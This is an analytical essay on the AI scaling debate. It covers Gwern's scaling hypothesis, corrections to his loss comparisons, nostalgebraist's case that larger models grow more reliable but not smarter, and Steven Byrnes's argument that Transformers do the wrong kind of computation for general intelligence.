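In Gwern's account, DeepMind held the weak hypothesis. Its leader, Demis Hassabis, is a neuroscientist by training, and the company was trying to reproduce the abilities of the mammalian brain one at a time. It would spend money to scale up a method that had solved a hard problem, as AlphaZero had with board games, but otherwise it made gradual improvements, and it had enough money to be patient. Google Brain was more practical and preferred large models that it could soon use in products such as Google Translate.

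OpenAI had fewer people and no such backer. It could not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting that the strong hypothesis was true. If the hypothesis was right, each success would attract money for a larger model. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and to raise that money it set up a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying in 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He also said that the ideas behind large neural networks had existed for years, but the field had lacked data, computing power and conviction. Gwern counts Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, among the few others who believed early on that scaling would work.

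The GPT-3 paper, on which Amodei and Sutskever are the last two names, is more restrained. Critics had pointed out that doubling the size of a model had recently raised the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by only 1.5%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues replied that the path was "still promising", since GPT-3 had gained 8 points without being given any examples. They made no claim there about general intelligence.

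Gwern, an outsider, inferred what the laboratories believed from their publications and their researchers' tweets. The inference fitted the facts at the time. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had announced another model of its kind larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. But in 2021 DeepMind published Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, so either DeepMind's leaders changed their minds quickly or they had never been as firmly against scaling as Gwern thought.

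### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

To show how much further scaling might go, Gwern says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.32 to 1.73, but the two numbers are almost certainly in different units.

The first comes from a graph in the GPT-2 paper, which shows a perplexity of about 10 on web pages. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to choose between. Gwern took the logarithm of 10 in base 2, which gives 3.32 bits. The second number comes from the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to their models, where $C$ is computing in petaflop/s-days:

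$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

The graph's formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. The graph has no unit label, but the unit is probably nats, because the graph continues the work of Kaplan and colleagues, who used nats, and their formula gives 1.76 nats for the same amount of computing. GPT-2's loss was 2.30 nats, so the fall to 1.73 is about a quarter, though the two figures are for different collections of text.

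Testing both models on the same text gives a better comparison. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 22 kinds of writing they had collected for training language models. They measured loss in bits per byte, and a byte of English text is nearly always one character.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (bits per word) | 5.16 | 4.36 | 16% |
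| LAMBADA, no examples (bits per answer) | 3.11 | 1.58 | 49% |
| Recent web pages (bits per byte) | 0.917 | 0.624 | 32% |
| The whole Pile (bits per byte) | 1.047 | 0.718 | 31% |

The loss did halve on LAMBADA, but on broad collections of text it fell by about a third. In one way this correction helps Gwern's case. Gwern calculated that a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of 1.24, 28% below GPT-3's, and asked what that would bring if a 50% drop had brought in-context learning. If the earlier drop was between a quarter and a third, the next one would be about as large.

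In other ways it weakens the case. The improvement varies so much between tests that no single loss figure can indicate how capable a model is. Of the 22 kinds of text, computer-generated mathematics problems showed the smallest improvement, 17%, although many of the numbers in them are random, so no model could predict them. The projection of 1.24 also assumes that the curve has no floor. Later results from Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor at 1.7 or 1.8 nats. They used different text and tokens, so the figures do not carry over exactly, but a floor anywhere near that level would keep the loss well above 1.24.

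### How well people predict text

The comparison with people was a bigger problem. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a model that reached the human level of about 0.7 bits per character would understand everything that people do. GPT-3 scored 0.72 on the Pile, which is close to that level, and 0.62 on the Pile's web pages, which is better. Yet nobody, including Gwern, thought that GPT-3 understood everything. GPT-2's scores on the same texts had been 0.35 and 0.22 bits above 0.7, already less than the gap of more than 0.4 bits that Gwern described.

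The figure of 0.7 is near the bottom of the range that the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. It does not measure how well people predict the text that GPT-3 was trained on. In a footnote, Gwern tried a different estimate, that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much computation. That estimate relied partly on a human perplexity of 12 for news sentences, which Gwern warned was highly extrapolated.

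Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced where the figure of 12 had come from. Researchers had asked people to rate how human some computer-generated sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings of a few small models, and extended it far beyond them. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the result and measured people directly, by having 60 participants make a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. People were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest.

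Some of the gap arose because people are not used to tokens, and it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people said which of two tokens really came next and how sure they were, and the researchers calculated perplexity from their answers. People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2, though partly because they are bad at giving exact probabilities.

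Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting text and writing it are different skills. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to each one, including rare names and odd formatting. So a model can predict text better than people long before it can write or reason as well as they do.

Gwern's argument can still hold, because it requires the model to predict as well as a person on every string of text, not just on average. A model can beat people on average by knowing more names and phrases, yet still do worse than them on the few passages that require thought. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that the models' advantage may come from stored knowledge and that they could still be poor at planning. Read this way, the pretraining thesis survives, but the average loss plotted on a scaling curve cannot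 show when a model has met Gwern's condition and reached general intelligence.

### Why GPT-3 convinced Gwern

Gwern had not always believed in scaling. In 2004, when Gwern first took an interest in AI, advocates of scaling seemed to Gwern to be practising numerology. The pretraining thesis seemed logically sound but unconvincing. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that could solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and predicting text might have been just as impractical.

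*The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways scaling could have failed in practice. Reasoning might leave such a faint trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The models might have to be unimaginably larger. The design might be incapable of abstraction, so progress would stop no matter how large the models grew. Or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to think.

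GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it counted against several of these at once. Its loss stayed on the predicted curve at a size where Gwern had expected it to level off. In-context learning appeared although nobody had designed the model for it, so the increase in size had added more than factual knowledge. And GPT-3 used only about twice as much computation as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, so governments and companies could afford to use a hundred or a thousand times more.

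This was good evidence that scaling still worked, and a reasonable basis for trying a much larger model. It was weaker evidence against the other doubts. The 2022 correction made the supply of text a serious concern again. One successful model also could not show that the design had no limits at larger scales. Gwern admitted having no idea which abilities the next fall in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did, so nostalgebraist could still object that the important ones might come too slowly to matter.

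## The case that larger models become more reliable but not smarter

Nostalgebraist developed this objection in two essays. The first, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, was a quick reaction from late May 2020 that started a long argument in the comments. Nostalgebraist wrote the second, *larger language models may disappoint you*, in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft, with notes correcting some of its claims.

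Both essays take language models seriously. Nostalgebraist thought most people were either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. On this view, neural networks had handled language badly before Transformers, and the new models were a huge advance, but most of that advance had come with the smallest ones, such as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Larger models mainly did the same things with fewer mistakes.

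### The step in dispute

The 2021 essay breaks the argument of enthusiasts such as Gwern into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling with more computing power and data. This takes no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss could fall all the way to the floor, where only the true unpredictability of text remains.
3. A model at the floor would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict an advanced mathematics textbook that well, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
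4. As loss falls, models get smarter fast enough for affordable increases in scale to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. The first three would hold whether general intelligence took 10 times as much computing or $10^{100}$ times as much. The abilities that matter might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Nostalgebraist planned but never wrote a section on a related idea from Sharma and Kaplan, who compared the structure of data to a pancake. A model would learn the broad directions first, and progress could slow when only the thin one remained.

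Gwern's main reason for believing the fourth step was that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2, so nostalgebraist mostly disputes the evidence for that comparison. If nostalgebraist is right, the fourth step is unsupported, but that does not show that scaling will fail.

### Flat curves and sudden jumps

In the comments on the first essay, nostalgebraist argued that task scores had risen less smoothly than loss had fallen, citing the appendix of the GPT-3 paper, which plots the score on every task against model size. Some curves had levelled off well below the scores of fine-tuned models, and others were too noisy to read. The curves for translation and passage completion looked better. Nostalgebraist concluded that few-shot learning showed no clear trend towards human level on most tasks.

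The commenter dxu read the same graphs differently and listed eight tasks or groups of tasks on which smaller models made little progress but larger ones then improved quickly. A flat stretch on a graph could mean that the design had reached its limit, or that it needed more parameters before the next jump. Nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise.

The scores that Brown and colleagues published support each of them in part. The table gives few-shot accuracy in per cent.

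| Task | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (filling gaps about news stories) | 86.6 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 55.6 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 75.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 91.0 |
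| CB (whether one statement follows from another) | 67.9 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 96.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 | – |

ReCoRD did level off, and OpenBookQA kept improving, but slowly. The last 13-fold increase in size added 4.6 points on OpenBookQA, and at that rate a model would have to be about 200,000 times larger than GPT-3 to close the gap with the best fine-tuned model. If the fourth step failed, results would look like this. PIQA, however, was a poor example. Nostalgebraist listed it among the tasks where the gap would probably never close, but GPT-3 had already passed the best fine-tuned model on it, though Brown and colleagues warned that some test questions may have been in the training text.

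Some of dxu's jumps were also real, so a flat stretch was not reliable evidence of a ceiling. Scores on BoolQ stayed flat between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters and then rose by 7 points with GPT-3, which scored nearly as well on a separate test set. On the hardest round of ANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models scored about as well as guessing. GPT-3 scored about 7 points above guessing, which was almost half the gap between guessing and the record, and chance variation on that test is only a little over 1 point. The jump on CB is more doubtful, because the score comes from only 56 questions and fell to 75.6% on the test set.

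Commenters also argued over who had predicted GPT-3's results. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the GPT-2 paper had predicted more general abilities from scaling, and that GPT-3 had confirmed it. Gwern compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the stereotypical hostile referee, for complaining that the GPT-3 paper had not examined the few tests that interested nostalgebraist in enough depth. When dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of this size, nostalgebraist answered that scores would rise as they had before and that fine-tuned models would stay well ahead. dxu thought this was too vague to count, since nobody had said beforehand what the curves would look like. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the prediction Kokotajlo cited. The only precise prediction that GPT-3 confirmed was about loss, which nostalgebraist never disputed.

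### A model 500 times smaller

BERT-Large, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. But nostalgebraist observed that a fine-tuned BERT-Large did about as well on most of the tasks where the GPT-3 paper compared them. On the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, BERT-Large averaged 69.0, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, and the best fine-tuned model averaged 89.0.

To nostalgebraist, this meant that GPT-3's scores were no sign of a new kind of intelligence, because a much smaller model could already do the same tasks. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT, so in this view, either it could do far more than its scores suggested or the extra parameters had added hardly anything.

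However, the averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the tasks and lost on four. It scored 92.0% to BERT-Large's 70.6% at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, while BERT-Large scored 69.6%.

The models also differed in more than size. BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 had 32 examples of each task in its prompt, or 256 in all. Nostalgebraist played this down, since some of the tasks have only a few hundred training examples. Over the whole benchmark, though, GPT-3 used about 1/500 as many examples as BERT-Large and had about 500 times as many parameters. BERT also uses the words on both sides of a position, while GPT-3 uses only those before it. Brown and colleagues suspected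 that this hurt GPT-3 on tasks like WiC that involve comparing two passages. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much smarter a GPT model becomes as it grows.

### A test like food in a maze

Nostalgebraist argued that a better test would reward the model for succeeding, just as researchers put food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it. Prompting GPT-3 provides no such reward. GPT-3 was trained to continue a text as its writer would have, and many writers are ignorant or careless, so a wrong answer can be a good prediction. Prompting can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

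Prompted tests can exaggerate the benefit of size. A model's score depends on whether it can do the task and whether it can identify the task from the prompt. Larger models are better at both, but people tend to attribute the whole improvement to a greater ability to do the task.

*larger language models may disappoint you* calls the alternative "ecological evaluation". Researchers would train the model on the task, so that it learns directly what counts as success. They could fine-tune the whole model, train a small component on top of the unchanged model, or build the model into a reinforcement learning agent that has to read text to earn its reward. If the model has a useful ability, training should bring it out. Nostalgebraist complained that the researchers who tested models this way mostly used small ones, while those who cared about scale relied on prompts.

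Training a model to reveal an ability might instead create that ability. Nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because adjusting only a network's bias terms, the constants it adds at each step, brings the benefits of full fine-tuning. That looks more like strengthening or weakening existing patterns than learning new ones.

A more serious problem is that working out what somebody wants is part of general intelligence. Marcus and Davis, for instance, required a system to reason broadly without being trained for every task. By that standard, a model that gets better at recognising tasks has become smarter, and nostalgebraist's test would exclude this improvement. The test is good for finding out what a model knows but less useful for measuring how general its intelligence is.

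The essay first said that nobody knew how GPT models would do on such a test. Nostalgebraist withdrew this in November 2021 after reading a paper from that March on P-tuning, a method that finds a good prompt by training instead of by hand. With P-tuning, GPT models did about as well on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. This suggests that GPT-3's modest scores were largely due to how it was prompted, and that they considerably understated what it could do. Nostalgebraist knew of no similar result for a model as large as GPT-3.

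### What the examples in a prompt do

The strongest part of nostalgebraist's case concerns few-shot learning. Brown and colleagues called it "meta-learning", which sounds like learning new tasks on the spot, though a footnote in their paper says the term also covers recognising a task from training. No model learns French from a hundred pairs of sentences, so nostalgebraist wondered what the examples were adding.

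Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this by having two smaller versions of GPT-3 translate French into English. They first repeated OpenAI's prompts, then tried a plainer prompt with only the names of the languages, colons and the French text. A third prompt introduced the answer as the flawless work of a masterful translator. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

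| Prompt | Examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The larger model scored higher with the plain prompt and no examples than with OpenAI's prompt and ten examples. Adding one example to the plain prompt lowered scores, because the models sometimes treated the example as the start of a story that the next sentence should continue.

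The pseudonymous blogger janus took these experiments further in a post that nostalgebraist quotes at length. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, the model often didn't attempt a translation and instead produced a blank line or more French. When it did translate, it seemed to do about as well as it did with examples. Janus also found that larger models gained more from the instruction alone, which left less for the examples to add.

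This result comes from one task and two models, whose sizes Reynolds and McDonell had to guess. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell could not check it because they could not fit that many examples into a prompt. But later work suggests the same conclusion. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) found that corrupting the source sentences in the examples did surprisingly little harm, while corrupting the translations could ruin the results. The examples seem to matter mostly because they show what the output should look like.

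Other results in the GPT-3 paper fit this explanation. GPT-3's average on SuperGLUE rose from 58.2 to 68.9 with one example of each task, and another 31 examples added only 4.3 points. In the first essay, nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth example of addition could convey that the forty-ninth had not. GPT-3 would hardly need examples if it had learned ordinary arithmetic in training. If it was instead working out the rules from the prompt, it had a general ability to reason about formal systems, which would be astonishing in a language model. To test this, nostalgebraist suggested giving it "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something else. The published scores suggest that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic in training. It got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with fifty. The 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example (73.0%)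 than with fifty (55.5%).

Word puzzles are harder to explain this way. In one puzzle, the model has to recover a word that has a random punctuation mark or space inserted between its letters. GPT-3 managed this 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues thought such puzzles were unlikely to occur in the training text, so GPT-3 seemed to be learning them from the prompt. They expected the balance between learning and recognition to vary from task to task. In another test, they defined six made-up words, such as "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), and GPT-3 used each one correctly in a sentence. Nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than most of the paper and could not understand why they had tried only six.

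In a comment on the 2021 essay, janus agreed that GPT-3 was capable of "meta-learning" and wrote that the term was misleading mainly for tasks like translation. To continue a long story, for example, a model has to take in new facts about its characters. Janus also described a case where the form of the prompt mattered more than examples. GPT-3 sorted five numbers correctly 28% of the time when given an instruction, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt imitated Python documentation and gave no examples. So recognition probably explains translation and simple addition, but GPT-3 could also learn some things from a prompt.

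### Why improvement might be gradual

In the 2021 essay, nostalgebraist also gives a theory of why scale should not produce sudden insight. Doubling the probability given to the right token always saves one bit of loss, whether the increase is from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. A model therefore gains most by improving its worst predictions, which is what nostalgebraist means by calling the loss convex. Each increase in size should disproportionately improve the weakest skills, so even a small model should be passable at most things. A larger model might seem to understand something 11% of the time instead of 10%, but no increase in size would make it suddenly begin to understand.

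This matched nostalgebraist's experience of running a blog-writing bot and reading tens of thousands of samples. Over three upgrades, the bot's model grew from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters. Each upgrade made an almost imperceptible difference, but the combined difference was noticeable. Larger models wrote for longer before making a mistake, but their mistakes were just as senseless. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing, before the summary turns into a cheerful film review.

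Gwern measured progress by how many samples one has to read to find a good one. Nostalgebraist objected that this ratio does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes. One student may fail half of a maths test because she never learned half of the methods. Another may know all the methods but fail at random, or get a problem right when it says "find X" and wrong when it says "solve for X". Nostalgebraist thought language models were like the second student, and found it hard to credit them with knowing anything. Nostalgebraist admitted that this was an impression, but it was based on far more reading than most people had done.

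The argument from convexity is weaker because it accounts for the benefit of a better prediction but not for how much of the network's capacity that prediction requires. A skill that is of little use until the whole procedure is in place could still appear abruptly, as addition seems to have done. Nostalgebraist knew of that exception in July, and in November added that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, showed sudden gains on some other tasks.

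Janus's reply raises the deeper problem that reliability can amount to a new ability, because reducing the rate of small errors can make a useless model dependable. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time.

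Nostalgebraist had not thought of this, and replied that ordinary writing also takes many steps and yet improves smoothly, so the effect must depend on the error rate being in the right range. But nostalgebraist conceded that any task with many steps must pass through that range. This is a large concession because proofs and computer programs are long chains of steps, so a model that only became more reliable could start producing them without becoming "smarter" in nostalgebraist's sense.

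### What the position predicted

*Larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would probably automate every routine language task that people could almost imagine giving to GPT-3. People would make wonderful things with them, and one might become a component of an AGI. But they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. GPT-4's stories would still contain errors such as Dumbledore dying and then coming back, though a little less often. Models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but this would remain one of their weaker skills and little would come of it.

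In the exchange with janus, nostalgebraist offered a speculative reason for that last prediction. Nostalgebraist's own reasoning felt like a game between a "babbler", which produces plausible arguments, and a critic, which rejects most of them. A language model resembled the babbler, because by the time it could detect a bad argument, the argument was already in its output and it had to continue from there. Nostalgebraist also suspected that Transformers store huge numbers of texts in compressed form and blend them, and that they are much worse at search. Because there was so much left to memorise, they could keep improving for a long time before this weakness showed.

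One expectation from 2020 had already failed by the end of 2021. Nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting for practical work, because a few days spent preparing training data gave better results. OpenAI then surprised nostalgebraist by releasing GPT-3 as a service that people used by writing prompts. In a later review of the first essay, nostalgebraist admits this mistake but stands by most of the criticism, including the complaint that OpenAI had spent its effort getting GPT-3 to reproduce BERT's results instead of looking for things that no earlier model could do.

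## The case that Transformers do the wrong kind of computation

Nostalgebraist speculated that Transformers are much worse at searching than at memorising. Steven Byrnes had already tried to work out why this might be so. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* he compares the calculations inside GPT-3 with those he thinks general intelligence needs, and suspects they are too different for extra size to compensate.

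Byrnes nearly deleted the essay instead of posting it. He mainly wanted to show that the question in its title was worth asking and that the answer was not obviously yes. In 2023 he added a notice that readers should not assume he still agrees with the essay, but he now holds its main conclusion with far more confidence.

### Imitating an algorithm can be very slow

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, chooses its moves using a tree search. It considers possible moves, then the replies to them, then the replies to those, and concentrates on the most promising branches. DeepMind's engineers programmed this procedure, so the neural network did not have to discover it during training.

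In principle, a network could learn tree search instead of having engineers program it. Some networks feed their results back into themselves and can carry out any computation, given enough steps. Byrnes thought it a big "if" whether training would lead such a network to tree search, and expected the result to be absurdly slow even if it did. A graphics chip does many multiplications at once. The network would use them to imitate a computer that takes one step at a time, and that imitated computer would run a search that the chip could have run in parallel from the start. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this might be a million times slower than the engineers' version. If general intelligence depends on a procedure that a Transformer can imitate only this inefficiently, a larger Transformer will not reach general intelligence in practice.

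Byrnes agreed with Sutton's Bitter Lesson, that general methods with enough computing power beat hand-built knowledge, but pointed out that this does not mean every general method can solve every problem. A plain feedforward network is also general, but no amount of computing power will make it do what a Transformer does. Byrnes believed that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, also runs a general method of the kind Sutton favoured, but a different one from GPT-3's.

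Gwern objected in the comments that tree search was a bad example. A network called TreeQN had already learned to plan over its own internal tree, with nothing like a millionfold slowdown. Gwern also argued that the network inside a program like AlphaZero plays very well without search, and bet that a larger network with 10 to 1,000 times more computing power could do anything the original network and search do together. Another commenter disputed this, citing a 2020 study of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. The commenter read the study as showing that MuZero without search played small-board Go worse than a program of strong amateur level. Gwern's range is also wide, and its upper end, a thousandfold increase, was the most that Gwern had suggested governments and companies could afford for all of scaling.

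Byrnes accepted much of the criticism. He had written about what deep neural networks in general cannot do efficiently, and he now saw that programmers could build far more from the usual operations than he had assumed. He revised the claim to say that any particular design, such as GPT's, will be extremely inefficient at some kinds of computation. To pin down the remaining disagreement, he listed six positions, starting with the most favourable to scaling:

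1. Any deep neural network will become an AGI if someone scales it up unchanged with suitable data, and this is how AGI will arrive.
2. That would work in principle, but people will keep improving the designs, so the first AGI will include some tweaks.
3. The tweaks are necessary.
4. The necessary changes are substantial additions to the computation.
5. Some key steps will not consist of the usual neural network operations at all.
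6. AGI will contain nothing even remotely like a deep neural network.

Byrnes guessed that Gwern was at 2, but Gwern said he was closer to 3. Byrnes divided his own probability among 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the two disagreed less than their essays suggest. Gwern expected researchers to find the missing details by trial and error once they could afford many failed training runs. Byrnes thought it quite possible that a whole algorithm was missing.

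### Searching for a model that fits

Byrnes had in mind a kind of computation called analysis by synthesis, in which a program recognises something by searching for what could have produced it. His example was reading handwritten digits. An ordinary network takes in the pixels and outputs an answer. Researchers had instead built ten models, each able to generate pictures of one digit, and compared how well each model accounted for a new picture. Their program made mistakes similar to people's.

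Ten models are enough for digits, but the world contains too many things for each to have its own model. Byrnes thought the brain solves this by combining models. A person can imagine a purple jar by running the models for "purple" and "jar" together, because their predictions are compatible. The models for "stationary" and "dancing" can't be combined this way because they contradict each other. In the comments, he gave the example of someone mentioning their banana blanket. The listener spends a couple of seconds searching for a combination that fits the phrase and everything else they know, and probably settles on a blanket with pictures of bananas on it.

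A search like this can continue for as long as the problem requires. Someone looking at a picture of a well-camouflaged animal may not see it at first, then recognise it after staring for a minute. The models are also easier to learn than direct answers. What happens when you differentiate both sides of an equation is fairly simple to learn, but the right first step for every possible proof is far too complicated. A person who knows the simple part can try steps until something works. People plan in a similar way. To fit a book into a nearly full bag, they imagine moving the book and the other contents in different ways until they find one that works.

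Byrnes also thought this was how people learn from so few examples. A student who reads about the physics concept of quantum capacitance builds it out of ideas they already have. Most ways of combining those ideas would contradict something else the student knows, so few remain, and a couple of good descriptions can be enough to learn the concept.

Even if people think this way, a machine may not have to. Byrnes wrote that the method felt essential to him but that he might be anthropomorphising. One commenter found the parts of the essay plausible but saw no argument that this kind of computation was necessary, and suggested one. The commenter argued that learning from few examples means coming close to Bayesian reasoning, the ideal way to update beliefs on evidence, and that for problems like these this requires models of how the evidence arose. A GPT model does not learn a general skill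 of building such models, the argument went, so it has to learn each one separately, which is harder. The commenter was least sure of this last step, but thought that mathematical analysis or simulation could test it.

### Three defects of an imitation

Byrnes strongly believed that GPT-3 had learned human-like concepts and could combine them much as people do. He thought it did this by learning to approximate the brain's search. In his account of the brain, promising models become active and send messages to one another, and contradictory ones compete. A single Transformer layer could carry out roughly one round of this exchange, with attention determining which models communicate. Because each layer adds a small change to the vector, GPT-3's 96 layers could carry out many rounds. Byrnes admitted that he had not thought this through in any detail, and he had no measurements of GPT-3 to support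 it.

An algorithm designed for this search would always do it, but a Transformer would imitate it only within the range of its training data. Byrnes expected this to cause three defects.

One argument is that training a Transformer takes far too many examples. A future GPT would learn to use the term "quantum capacitance" properly after reading a great deal of text that uses it, but Byrnes doubted that one good explanation in the training data would be enough. He doubted even more that the model could invent the concept. These doubts were about learning through permanent changes to the parameters. He had little doubt that GPT-3 could respond quickly and flexibly to new ideas in a prompt, but thought this would take it no more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts common in its training text.

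Another argument is that the fixed number of layers limits how long the model can deliberate. If GPT-3's layers reproduce about the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search, the model can never continue that search, as a person can by looking at a picture for another minute.

Finally, Byrnes predicted, with less confidence, that the imitation would break down outside the range of the model's training, and the model would behave very strangely.

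He put less emphasis on GPT-3's lack of a body, vision and rewards. These might matter a great deal, but he thought OpenAI probably just hadn't got around to adding them.

### Scratch pads and other replies

The most important reply concerned the limit on deliberation. A commenter had seen GPT-3 fail some questions when it answered directly, but get them right when the prompt encouraged it to talk through the problem. The model can use its own text as a scratch pad, and each new token gives it another pass through all 96 layers.

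Byrnes agreed that this would help somewhat, but doubted that it would let a model build one new idea on another. If the model developed an idea and wrote it down, it would have to make sense of the idea again on the next pass, which might take 30 layers and leave too few to build on it. Another participant asked why the other 66 layers, or the larger number in a future model, would not be enough. Byrnes conceded that more layers would allow more steps. But inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many of which depend on earlier ones, and he expected some limit, though he did not know where it was. One possible remedy was for a person to notice a promising idea in the model's output, write 20 paragraphs that rely on it, and fine-tune the model on them. The idea would then be in the parameters, and the model could build on it.

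The scratch pad also offers a way around the tree-search problem. As one commenter suggested, a model that can write text can also write commands for an ordinary computer, which would then run the algorithm at full speed.

Another commenter objected that people are also very inefficient at many algorithms. The commenter found multiplying even tiny matrices mentally much harder than driving a car, yet people are generally intelligent. Byrnes replied that people have no direct access to the calculations in their own brains, just as GPT-3 would do badly if asked to simulate one of its attention layers in text. This is a good answer about what brains compute, but the objection still shows that a general intelligence can be very bad at running particular algorithms. Inefficiency matters only if the algorithm is essential, and Byrnes had not shown that it was.

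The same commenter bet that the first AGI would include a GPT-like component that was critical to its performance but only one part of the system, like the neural networks inside AlphaGo. Byrnes thought this was possible, but noted that new algorithms sometimes replace old ones completely. GPT-3, for example, contains no LSTM.

A longer reply argued that Transformers differ from most neural networks in a way Byrnes had overlooked. In a plain network, training fixes the numbers that multiply the input, but attention weights depend on the input, so a Transformer in effect sets some of its own multipliers for each prompt. The commenter thought this might let the model learn a new task while reading. Byrnes admitted he had not thought of this as a special feature of Transformers and agreed that it probably widened the range of calculations they could do. But attention weights are not the parameters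 that training adjusts, and he saw no reason to count changes in them as learning without a further argument.

### Byrnes's views in 2025 and 2026

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, even with other kinds of data, reinforcement learning and additional software around them. He wrote that he could be wrong, and did not argue for the prediction there. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He wrote that current AI could not, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention.

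Byrnes expects a different kind of AI mainly because of the human cortex, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, yet the same design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he concludes that researchers have yet to discover at least one very powerful learning algorithm. This is a good reason to think another route to general intelligence exists, but it does not show that Transformers cannot achieve it.

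He expects the new algorithm to need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card could train it to human level. As evidence that algorithms differ in this way, he cites the 2020 scaling laws, in which LSTMs and Transformers follow different curves. That shows that a new algorithm could have its own curve, but not that it would need so much less computing power. To explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet, he points out that people were also slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He guesses that AGI will arrive in "probably 5–25 years".

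Some researchers are already building alternatives. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, describes the approach of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. His system would compress its observations into a more abstract form and make predictions about that form, instead of predicting every word or pixel. Byrnes hopes that attempts to reproduce the cortex's algorithm keep failing for now, because he thinks nobody knows how to make the result safe.

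In June 2026 Byrnes clarified that he did not expect language models to stop improving. Chess engines get better every year without learning to do anything else, and he thinks language models may also keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter.

He had returned to the scratch pad a few months earlier, in the discussion of Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Continual learning means continuing to learn after training is over, as people do. Byrnes imagines training a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

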